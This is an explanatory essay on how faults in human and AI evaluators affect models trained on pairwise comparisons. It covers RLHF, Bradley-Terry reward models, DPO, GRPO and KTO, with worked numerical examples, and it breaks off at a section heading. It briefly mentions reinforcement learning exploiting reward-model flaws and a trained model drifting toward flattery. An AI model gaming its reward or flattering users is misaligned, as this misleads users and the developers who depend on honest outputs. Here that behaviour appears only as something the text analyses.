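# Which kinds of evaluator corruption change what a comparison-trained AI prefers

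## How an AI learns from comparisons, and how its evaluators go wrong

Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, on judgments of which of two outputs is better. An evaluator, or rater, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two answers to the same question and picks one. Over many thousands of these picks, the system learns to produce more of what evaluators prefer. Both human and AI evaluators make mistakes, but not all of their mistakes affect the system they help train.

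Suppose two evaluators score answers out of ten. One marks every answer two points too low. The other is fair except for giving flattering answers two extra points. If an accurate answer deserves a 7 and a flattering one deserves a 6, the first evaluator gives them 5 and 4, so the accurate answer still wins. The second gives them 7 and 8, so the worse answer wins. Anyone who wanted to know how good the answers are would have to correct both evaluators. Someone training an AI on comparisons would only have to correct the second, because the training depends on which answer scored higher, and taking two points off both answers doesn't change that.

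The flattery bonus isn't always harmful either. If both answers flatter, it cancels. If the accurate answer deserves a 9, its lead shrinks from three points to one, but it still wins. The wrong answer wins only when the real difference is smaller than the bonus. Close calls do come up. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert shows two nearly identical answers that ChatGPT offered him side by side.

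Evaluator corruption, in the broad sense, occurs whenever an evaluator's judgments differ from the ones the job calls for. A tired evaluator can be corrupted in this sense without being dishonest. The outcome that matters is the learned preference, which is how the trained system ranks possible outputs and how strongly it prefers one to another.

### From a prompt to a trained model

The best-known way to train an AI on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides it into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a text-predicting model on good sample answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing it. Next, the model writes two outputs for each prompt, an evaluator picks one, and a separate reward model learns from the picks to predict how good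 any output is. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model.

One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer. The training data includes only the prompt, the two answers and which one was preferred, so it can't show whether the right name, the caution or the extra length made the difference.

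The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. To get from picks to numbers, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, and d is the gap r(A) − r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The gap between two scores is measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the evaluator prefers A, a gap of 1 logit means 73%, and a gap of 2 logits means 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives a high probability to the evaluators' actual picks. The loss on each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the actual pick. The loss is about 0.31 if P was 73% and 1.31 if P was 27%.

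The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the preferences unchanged, so the harsh evaluator's two-point deduction has no effect on them. He also warns that the formula is "a useful approximation, not a law of nature."

Reward models have flaws, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. So developers don't maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

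average reward − τ × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Because of this penalty, the size of the gaps between rewards matters as well as the order of the rewards. If evaluators make a real improvement look slight, the reward for it may be too small to outweigh the penalty for a large move, and the trained model changes less than it should. The penalty applies whether a move is good or bad, so it holds back a move towards flattery as well as one towards accuracy.

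Some methods use fewer steps. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In rejection sampling, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune on the highest-scoring answer (the argmax). All of these methods start from the evaluators' picks, so the evaluators' faults can affect the model under any of them.

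### Who does the judging

RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several methods developers use after a model's initial training. Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, describes it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than an evaluator, checks the answer to a maths problem, for example. Comparisons are useful for qualities that have no answer key, such as tone, clarity and tact.

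Production teams keep updating their preference data and reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Raters have time to change during a single contract for human comparisons. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such a contract might run for six weeks, with a delivery every week, and that a smaller one costs around $500,000.

AI models now do much of the judging. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, says that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. He reports that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. The AI judge gets the prompt, two outputs labeled A and B, and some written principles or a list of criteria, and it picks the better output. In early versions, developers checked which letter the judge model thought more probable. Newer judges write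 out their reasoning before choosing.

Some recent methods use the judge throughout training. In one method, which *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses as a baseline, the model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, an AI judge compares every pair, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

Leading laboratories still use human raters, but they guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models, so they have little evidence for tracing a fault in a model back to its evaluators. Anthropic (2026), in its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentions "substantial post-training" towards the values in the model's constitution, a document of principles, but doesn't describe the method. DeepSeek discloses more about the structure of its training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes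 training more than ten specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then training a single model to match their output probabilities. If faulty evaluators had shaped one specialist, the merged model would presumably pick up the fault too, even though those evaluators never judged its outputs.

### The case for comparing

Almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as secondary data, as Lambert says in his lecture on preference data. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an early argument for using comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post from his AI control blog, hosted on Arbital. He imagined having to express approval of an action as a number between 0 and 1, and found it hard. A sensible number depends on what the system can do and on what else it might have done. The scores also have to reflect slight differences in quality, or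 the system gains nothing by making small improvements, yet they must stay extremely consistent across judgments. A rater who only has to say which of two actions is better avoids most of these difficulties.

Christiano recognized that comparisons need not be transitive. A rater may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so it's unclear what a system that learns from such a rater should aim for. He proposed treating the comparison as the payoff in a zero-sum game, where each player puts forward an output and the preferred one wins. If training converges, it converges to the game's minimax equilibrium, an output or mix of outputs that no alternative reliably beats. In the example, if each output wins by the same margin, the system produces each a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Christiano thought this was fine for most uses he had in mind,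 though he granted that it might not be sensible even if no other solution could be.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives every output one score, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the votes run evenly around the cycle, it gives all three outputs the same score. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, but Lambert lists intransitive preferences, along with preferences that shift during labelling, among the reasons why a single reward score lacks the support it seems to get from economists' utility theory.

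Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested learning from comparisons at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and later systems kept their basic design. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots that had learned from the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

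They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. Their experiment with comparisons and scores didn't test this, because it used an error-free program in place of a human rater. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact scores were hard to predict. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games.

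AI judges also have trouble with absolute scales. *QUEST* (2026), which covers the training of AI research agents, describes a judge that scored reports 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. About half of the scores were near the maximum, and good and poor reports scored much the same. The developers then had the judge decide whether each report won, tied or lost against one from a stronger model. The model in training lost nearly every time, so scores fell towards zero and were useless too. Switching to comparisons is therefore not enough by itself, because a comparison gives hardly any information when its result is predictable. The developers eventually used a different pairwise design.

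Comparing two texts also takes more effort than rating one. Rating a climate-denialist text as harmful, an example from *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), is easy, but deciding which of two decent climate explainers to recommend more strongly requires keeping both in mind. The comparison may well be more instructive, too.

### Four classes of fault

Training uses the gap between two outputs' scores, so it makes sense to sort evaluators' faults by their effect on that gap. A level shift raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Scale compression shrinks the differences between scores but keeps their order. Random error favours no particular output or feature. Output-specific bias, which statisticians call a rater-by-item interaction, depends on which output the evaluator is judging, so it raises one output in a pair more than the other.

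Here are the accurate answer worth 7 and the flattering answer worth 6 again, on the assumption that one point equals one logit.

| Evaluator | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | Gap | Chance that the accurate answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| Level shift: takes two points off everything | 5 | 4 | 1 | 73% |
| Scale compression: halves every distance from 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
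| Random error: flips a coin one time in ten | 7 | 6 | 1 | 71% |
| Output-specific bias: adds two points for flattery | 7 | 8 | −1 | 27% |

Only the output-specific bias causes a rank reversal, placing the worse output above the better one. Compression and random error leave the accurate answer ahead, but by less. Christiano and colleagues built the coin flip into their 2017 reward model because they assumed that people make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, even a vastly better output wins only 95% of the time.

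Most of the familiar complaints about raters have an obvious place in this scheme, at least provisionally. Severity, a rater's overall harshness, is a level shift, so long as the rater is equally harsh with everything. Avoiding the ends of the scale is scale compression. Crowding against one end has a similar effect: *Resorting Media Ratings*, the documentation for a ranking program, describes users' ratings that clump towards the extremes until the mediocre and the excellent are hard to tell apart. (Strictly, that goes beyond compression, since outputs that share the top mark have lost their order as well.)

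Carelessness often produces random error, but a rater who skims may judge by the opening lines and so favour outputs that start well. Lambert calls this prefix bias and lists it among the common biases in preference data. A liking for length or flattery is always output-specific. Lambert considers length easier to detect and correct in training, while flattery works on human weaknesses that the instructions to raters seldom mention.

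The halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score on every criterion, is harder to classify because it can take different forms. If a polished style raises one answer's marks for accuracy and safety as well as for style, the halo is an output-specific bias. If the rater's impression is of the chatbot in general and raises both answers' marks equally, it is a level shift. If the rater's overall impression is sound but makes the scores for an answer's strengths and weaknesses too similar, the halo compresses the scale between criteria, which may do little harm to the overall choice.

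Drift is a change in an evaluator's behaviour over time. The term describes when a fault arises, not what kind of fault it is. Over a six-week contract, one rater might grow harsher, another might start scoring closer to the middle of the scale, a third might stop reading carefully, and a fourth might slowly come to favour bullet points. Each of these faults belongs to a different class, so a developer who knows only that the raters drifted can infer almost nothing about whether the trained model's preferences will change.

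Lambert repeats, only as a rule of thumb, a claim from early debates about AI feedback that human judgments have high noise and low bias, while AI judgments have low noise and high bias. Under this scheme, if the claim holds, a developer who replaces people with an AI judge trades errors that more data tends to average out for errors that the trained model learns more exactly with more data.

### Direct and constructed pairs

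All of this assumes that one evaluator sees both outputs at once, which I will call a direct pair. In much training data, raters instead score outputs one at a time, and someone later derives comparisons from the scores. I will call these constructed pairs. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset from 2023, each pair consists of the highest-rated answer to a prompt and a randomly chosen lower-rated one, as Lambert explains in his chapter on preference data.

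A harsh evaluator is no longer harmless when pairs are constructed from separately scored answers. Suppose she gives a 5 to an accurate answer worth 7, while a fair colleague gives a 6 to a flattering answer worth 6. The flattering answer wins, although neither evaluator favors flattery. A single rater can produce the same result by scoring the accurate answer on a day when she is harsh and the flattering one on a day when she is lenient. In both cases, a level shift within each rater or day acts on the pair like an output-specific bias. Statistical methods such as the many-facet Rasch model estimate each rater's severity so that analysts can remove it before comparing scores from different raters.

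Some data falls between plain comparisons and ratings, because raters often choose the better of two outputs and also mark how much better it is. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale for this, then reduced the answers to a win or loss for the reward model. This discarded the raters' habits in using the scale, along with any information about strength of preference. Meta kept the strength of preference for Llama 2 by adding a margin to the loss, which trained the reward model to leave a larger gap in reward when raters had strongly preferred the winner. Under that loss, a rater who avoids strong verdicts directly weakens what the reward model learns. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

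Constructing pairs from independent scores, instead of judging them directly, probably hurts performance much more on some tasks than on others. *MatrixReward* (2026) provides one measurement. Its method, which builds rewards from an AI judge's pairwise verdicts on each criterion, averaged 63.02 across four benchmarks. A version that built the same matrix of comparisons from independent scores averaged 57.86, which was 5.16 points lower but still 1.77 above the best of the ordinary scoring methods. If a single judge model gave all the scores, a mixture of harsh and lenient raters can't explain the loss. A likelier explanation is the problem found in *QUEST*, where a judge's scores bunched together when it had nothing to compare against, leaving little contrast to recover afterwards.

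## What the mathematics says about level shifts

A constant error cancels when an evaluator compares two outputs. Short proofs show that it also stays harmless through the rest of training, provided that it is the same for every output for a given prompt.

In the reward model, a constant c drops out of the gap between two scores:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

The Bradley-Terry probability and the training loss depend only on the gap between the two outputs' scores, so adding a constant c to both scores changes neither. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt. A rater who scores answers to medical questions two points too low and poems one point too high therefore chooses each output with the same probability as a fair rater.

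Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, so no number of comparisons can show which is the true one. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore show that one answer beats another by a logit, but not whether either answer is good. Developers often choose among equivalent functions by shifting the rewards until they average zero.

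Reward models trained on ratings, unlike those trained on comparisons, can learn a level shift. If training penalises the squared difference between the model's score and the rater's, a rater who marks everything two points down teaches the model to do the same, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show in *Poolwise* (2026). This need not affect the final system, because the next stage of training is also unaffected by a constant added to every score.

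### From scores to the trained model

Reinforcement learning looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. (The strength of that penalty is τ in the previous section's formula and β in most of the papers discussed here.) Adding c to every reward for a prompt raises any model's average reward for that prompt by exactly c, because the model's output probabilities add up to 1. The penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, so every model's total rises by the same amount and the same model still has the highest total.

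There is also an explicit formula for the best model, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work. If P₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving output y, the optimum is

P(y) = P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c to every reward multiplies both Z and each output's term by e^(c/β), so the factor cancels.

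Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, the starting model gives each equal probability, and β is 1. A fair evaluator scores them 6, 5 and 3, respectively. The equal starting probabilities drop out, leaving e^6 (about 403), e^5 (about 148) and e^3 (about 20). These terms add up to about 572, so A's share is 403/572, or 70.5%.

| Evaluator | Scores for A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
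| Fair | 6, 5, 3 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Takes two points off everything | 4, 3, 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Adds two points to B alone | 6, 7, 3 | 26.5% | 72.1% | 1.3% |

The bonus for B cuts C's probability by more than half, although C's own score hasn't changed. A remains about 20 times as likely as C under all three evaluators. An error on one output distorts that output's probability relative to all the others, but leaves the ratios among the others unchanged.

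Subtracting two points from every score also has no effect when the starting probabilities are unequal. If the model began with A at 10%, B at 60% and C at 30%, training would lead to 29.8%, 65.8% and 4.4% with either the fair scores or the lowered ones. B would stay ahead of A despite scoring lower, because the penalty keeps the model close to its starting probabilities.

Real training only approximates this optimum. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, a second model learns to predict the reward, and training reinforces an output according to how far its reward exceeds the prediction. The second model eventually learns to predict a permanent level shift too. If an AI judge suddenly became harsher mid-training, every output would presumably score below its prediction until the predictions caught up. That would waste some training, but it wouldn't favour any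 particular answer for long.

### Methods with the cancellation built in

Direct preference optimization (DPO) wouldn't work if prompt-wide constants mattered. Rafailov and colleagues began by solving the formula for the optimum for the reward:

r(y) = β log(P(y)/P₀(y)) + β log Z

This expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, except for Z. Computing Z means summing over every answer the model could possibly write, which is far too expensive. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it vanishes when one reward is subtracted from the other:

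r(A) − r(B) = β log(P(A)/P₀(A)) − β log(P(B)/P₀(B))

Putting this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can calculate from the language model alone. In the example with three answers, the fair optimum corresponds to rewards of 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25. These are 6, 5 and 3 with 5.25 subtracted from each, so the gaps are the same. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every set of equivalent rewards includes one that DPO can represent, so DPO loses only the constant.

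Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes level shifts by a simpler route. For each question, the model being trained writes a group of answers (64 of them in that project), and a reward model scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

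Scores of 6, 5 and 3 give advantages of 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 give the same advantages, because every score and the mean fall by two. If only B's score rises, from 5 to 7, the advantages become 0.39, 0.98 and −1.37, and training pushes hardest towards B. DeepSeekMath describes this calculation as well suited to reward models, since they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Those comparisons don't determine how a score for one question relates to a score for another.

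Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, rewrite the advantage using only differences between pairs of rewards, so a constant added to every reward in a group cancels out. In a group of two, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero.

They also show that GRPO doesn't generally reach the optimum given above, so the percentages in the table don't apply to it. It would reach that optimum if it dropped the division by the standard deviation and used the ordinary KL penalty. With or without these changes, subtracting the mean removes the level shift.

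Developers sometimes add several rewards together, say one for accuracy and one for tone. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling and shifting each reward can then change how GRPO orders outputs. The change must come from the rescaling. If a judge adds two points to every accuracy score, every total rises by two points, and subtracting the group mean removes them, but doubling every accuracy score gives accuracy more weight relative to tone.

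### Comparing long stretches of behaviour

Chatbot training usually treats a whole answer as one action with one reward. A robot takes many actions, and its evaluators compare stretches of behaviour, as they did in the backflip experiment. Researchers usually assume that evaluators prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. More errors can then go undetected, because the rewards for individual steps can change a good deal without affecting the totals.

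In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which reward functions would produce the same data, given unlimited comparisons from an evaluator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

Their Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons of whole trajectories, from a starting situation onwards. These comparisons fix the reward function except for two kinds of change. Rewards for steps that the robot could never reach can be anything, which is no surprise. The other change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every situation and alters the reward for each step:

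new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

The discount rate γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a robot might earn a bonus for entering a doorway and lose it on leaving. When the discounted rewards are added up, whatever Φ contributes at one step is canceled at the next, and only −Φ(starting situation) remains. The theorem requires Φ to have the same value, k, in every starting situation, so the total for every trajectory drops by k, which is again a level shift.

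A single constant k applies to all trajectories here because these imaginary evaluators can compare trajectories that start in different places. Chatbot evaluators only compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant.

Theorem 3.8 covers richer data, in which evaluators compare fragments of any length, including single steps and empty fragments. These comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. An empty fragment has a total reward of zero, which gives the comparisons a zero point, so an evaluator who compares a step with an empty fragment is judging whether the step is better than nothing. An evaluator who prefers the step 73% of the time values it at +1 on the logit scale, and one who prefers it 27% of the time values it at −1.

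Comparisons that can reveal the true level of the rewards can also pass on an error in that level, which makes a level shift dangerous. If an evaluator takes two points off every step, a step worth +1 looks like −1 and usually loses to taking no step. The reward model then learns that a useful step is harmful.

Comparisons of whole trajectories are enough to identify the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity these comparisons leave about the reward doesn't affect which policy is best in the environment where the comparisons took place. This fails if the evaluator never makes mistakes, because a perfect evaluator's choices reveal only the order of the options. A noisy evaluator picks the better option more often when the gap in reward is larger, so the frequencies of its choices also reveal the size of the gap.

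*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where knowing the order of outcomes isn't enough to choose the best action. A safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the robot should take it, but if the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the robot should play safe. In both cases, a perfect evaluator who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing.

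The theorems depend on unlimited data and on evaluators who choose according to the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues think people are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly. The guarantees also don't extend to a new environment where the robot can reach situations it couldn't reach before, because the comparisons contained no information about them.

### When a task can end early

Knox and colleagues found a serious exception in tasks of varying length. Suppose an agent in a simple grid world loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal. A 4-step route totals −4 and a 10-step route totals −10, so the agent should take the shorter one. If two points are added to every step, the routes total +4 and +10, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

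Comparisons of equal-length segments can't distinguish these two reward functions. If two segments have two steps each, both total −2 under the first function and +2 under the second, so the difference between them is zero in both cases. Adding c to every step adds c × n to any segment of n steps, which cancels when the segments are the same length. Training could therefore produce either function, but only one makes the agent finish its task.

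In experiments on grid worlds that could end early, Knox and colleagues saw catastrophically poor performance with both simulated and human preferences unless they added a stopgap fix. Tasks that never end don't have this problem. Neither do tasks with a fixed length, because a level shift adds the same amount to every route. Knox and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why researchers so often force their tasks to a fixed length.

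This agrees with Skalse and colleagues' results. If a task never ends, setting Φ to the same number everywhere adds the same amount to every step, so the shift is a harmless case of potential shaping. If a task can end, Φ has to be zero in its final situations, so adding a constant to every step is no longer potential shaping.

Knox and colleagues prefer to solve this by changing the assumption about what evaluators judge. They suggest that people often prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best available decisions. When adding a constant to every step changes which decisions are best, it also changes the regret, so comparisons based on regret would expose the error. Their regret model also predicted their study participants' choices better than the usual model did.

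A chatbot that gets one reward for a whole answer receives any constant only once, however long the answer is. If developers instead reward each step of a long piece of reasoning, the constant is added at every step and the danger returns. DeepSeekMath tested a version of GRPO that rewards steps but happens to avoid this problem. It subtracts the average of all the step scores in the group before adding up the steps, which removes the constant before the length of an answer can multiply it. The zero point is then the average step score in that group, which may not be the right one.

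### Scores from different raters

The cancellation also fails in constructed pairs whose two scores come from different raters:

recorded gap = true gap − (severity of A's rater − severity of B's rater)

When different raters score two answers, the better answer ranks lower if its lead is smaller than its rater's extra severity. For example, an answer worth 6, scored by a rater who is two points too harsh, gets a 4 and loses to a fairly scored answer worth 5. Mixing raters is therefore most likely to reverse the order of answers that are similar in quality. How often this happens depends on how much real raters differ in severity, which statisticians have measured.

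The surest protection is to compare only judgments from the same rater. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to response times. People often choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are quick in general. The method therefore ranks response times only against others from the same rater or session, which cancels out each person's usual speed. In simulations where speed varied between raters, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

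When only separate scores are available, reducing them to each rater's ranking removes differences in severity but also discards useful information. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) examines reviewers whose scales may be distorted in arbitrary ways, even by an adversary, and presents methods using the scores that always do better than methods using only the rankings. For instance, if each reviewer scores just one paper, there are no rankings to use, but the scores still contain a little information.

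Constructed pairs can be unreliable even without a mixture of raters, as the *MatrixReward* results suggested. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared pairs built from direct comparisons with pairs built from separate scores, using two AI judges and 300 situations with six candidate answers each. One judge built the pairs and the other checked them. For pairs built from direct comparisons, the second judge agreed with 87% or 90% of the choices, depending on which judge did the checking. For pairs built from separate scores, it agreed with 53% or 47%, about the rate expected by chance. The test measures agreement between two models, which could agree on a wrong answer. Separate scores for overall quality were more consistent than the scores behind these pairs, so the unreliability seems to depend on what the judge has to score.

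An output can also cause a shift. Suppose answer A opens with an insult, and the irritated rater becomes two points harsher. If she reads both answers before scoring either, both lose two points and the comparison between them is unaffected. If she had already scored B, only A loses points. If she scores answers one at a time, she may still be irritated at the next prompt and give an unrelated answer a lower score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's proof allows the size of the shift to depend on the outputs, but only if every output for the same prompt shifts by the same amount. Outputs that influence their evaluators often won't meet that condition.

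### Choosing across prompts

Even a shift that is the same for every answer to a prompt can do harm if developers compare answers to different prompts. They may do this to build a training set, for example by scoring thousands of answers and keeping the top 30%. A judge who is too harsh on medical questions would still rank the medical answers correctly, but fewer of them would be kept.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the effect of such shifts on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, the researchers took the average score of twelve other answers to a prompt and subtracted it from the scores of the four answers. This can't change the ranking within a prompt, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers and lowered their average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points. With the original scores,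 the selected answers had averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection, so the largest loss removed most of the benefit of selecting by score.

The constants in this experiment came from the researchers rather than from faulty raters. They did harm because the original scores contained real information about which prompts had better answers. The researchers also trained reward models with and without each prompt's average rating. Without it, the larger model ranked answers within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.118 points lower, so a developer who checked only the usual accuracy figure would have chosen the worse model for selecting across prompts.

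It is unclear whether any of this affects a finished chatbot. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data selected with and without the shift and detected no difference. Rejection sampling avoids the issue if developers keep the best answer to each prompt, because the constant doesn't change which answer scores highest.

### Pass marks and good/bad labels

A rater using a fixed pass mark compares each output with a number instead of with another output, so no second score cancels the shift. If the pass mark is 4.5, a fair rater passes answers A and B, worth 6 and 5, and fails C, worth 3. A rater who is two points too harsh scores them 4, 3 and 1 and fails all three, while one who is two points too lenient passes all three, even though both would have ranked the answers correctly.

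This matters for training because some methods learn from labels on single outputs. *KTO* (2024) introduced one of the best known, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label marking each output as desirable or undesirable, and developers who have scores instead can convert them to labels with a threshold. Training then makes desirable outputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely, relative to a reference point based on how far the model has moved from its starting point.

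A single harsh rater can't reverse the order of two answers this way, because they never fail a better answer while passing a worse one. But A and C now get the same label. Several raters together can reverse the order. If a harsh rater fails an answer worth 6 and a fair one passes an answer worth 5, training pushes towards the worse answer.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples, gave the remaining ones more weight, and still got a better model than DPO produced. This suggests that a random shortage of passes may do little harm, but a harsh rater relabels borderline passes as failures, which gives the model wrong labels as well as fewer desirable examples. KTO largely ignores examples that contradict what the model has already learned very strongly, which should protect it from glaring mistakes but is unlikely to help much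 with borderline answers.

The paper also proves that comparisons can't supply the missing level. Adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt doesn't change the best policy or the Bradley-Terry preferences, but it changes how good each output seems to someone with a fixed reference point. On the logistic scale that KTO uses, with β at 1, an output one unit above the reference point has a value of 0.73. If every output's reward falls by two units, that value drops to 0.27, although the output wins as many comparisons as before.

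Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, deliberately use this sensitivity to pass marks. Their reward model estimates both an output's average quality and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine either, so they add labels showing whether each output clears a low mark and a high mark, which are always enough to determine both. If an output clears a mark of 4 with probability 84% and a mark of 6 with probability 16%, its average must be 5 and its standard deviation 1. If the judge is two points too harsh, the probabilities fall to 16% and about 0.1%, and the same calculation gives an average of 3, so the reward is too low by the full two points.

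Setting the marks on a curve avoids this problem, at least when the shift is uniform. The method subtracts the training set's average score and places the marks at chosen percentiles, so if the judge takes two points off every score, the marks also drop by two points. Doing this separately for each rater would also remove differences in severity, but only if the raters judged equally good outputs. A rater who happened to get the worst outputs would look harsh, and the correction would be unfair to the outputs that other raters judged.

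### The ends of the scale

All of these proofs assume that the evaluator can record the shifted score. On a scale from 1 to 10, a lenient rater who adds two points can't give an 11 to an answer worth 9, so she gives it a 10, the same score she gives an answer worth 8. Her scores no longer show the one-point difference between the two answers. A harsh rater who subtracts two points loses the same difference at the bottom of the scale, where answers worth 3 and 2 both get a 1.

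If those tied scores go into GRPO and every answer in the group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If developers build pairs from them, they have to drop the tie or break it arbitrarily. The problem grows as models improve, because more of their answers score near the top, where even mild leniency hides the differences between good and excellent answers. The judge in *QUEST* had this problem, though leniency may not have been the cause. An evaluator who directly picks the better of two answers doesn't have to fit them onto a scale, so being lenient doesn't stop her from noticing that one is better.

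## What the mathematics says about compressed scales, random errors and pooled raters

A rater who halves every score turns A's 6, B's 5 and C's 3 into 3, 2.5 and 1.5. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps between scores halve, and the trained model's probabilities depend on those gaps. With equal starting probabilities and β at 1, training on fair scores leads to 70.5% for A, 25.9% for B and 3.5% for C, while training on the halved scores leads to 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%. The model still prefers A, but it gives the worst answer more than three times as often as it would with fair scores.

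Halving every score is equivalent to doubling β, the strength of the KL penalty. Developers can therefore undo uniform compression by halving β, and they may do so without knowing it if they try several values and keep the one that works best. GRPO undoes it automatically because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any common multiplier. But no single value of β can correct for raters who compress some subjects more than others. If raters are timid about medical answers and decisive about poems, the model will learn more from the poems.

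When a rater compares two answers directly, compression only matters if the rater's choices are partly random. A rater who always picks the answer with the higher private score will pick the same one however close the two scores are, but one who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula will pick it less often as the scores get closer.

### Uneven compression

Raters may also compress one part of the scale more than the rest. Suppose half the people who ask a question are experts and half are beginners. A technical answer is worth 10 to an expert and 4 to a beginner, while a plain answer is worth 6 to either. If the model can't tell who is asking, it should give the technical answer, which is worth 7 on average.

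If raters are reluctant to give top marks, they might record the 10 as a 7 but leave the 6 and the 4 alone. The three scores stay in the same order, but the technical answer now averages 5.5 and loses to the plain one, which averages 6. Halving every score would not reverse the preference, because it would halve both averages. A model that could distinguish experts from beginners would still prefer the right answer for each, because 7 still beats 6 for experts and 6 still beats 4 for beginners. The same reversal happens if the expert and the beginner are two raters whose scores a developer averages.

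Kaufmann and colleagues point out that strength of preference also helps a reward model generalize. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, the model can infer that they prefer B to C without a direct comparison. It can't make this inference if raters make every preference look slight.

### Slow training

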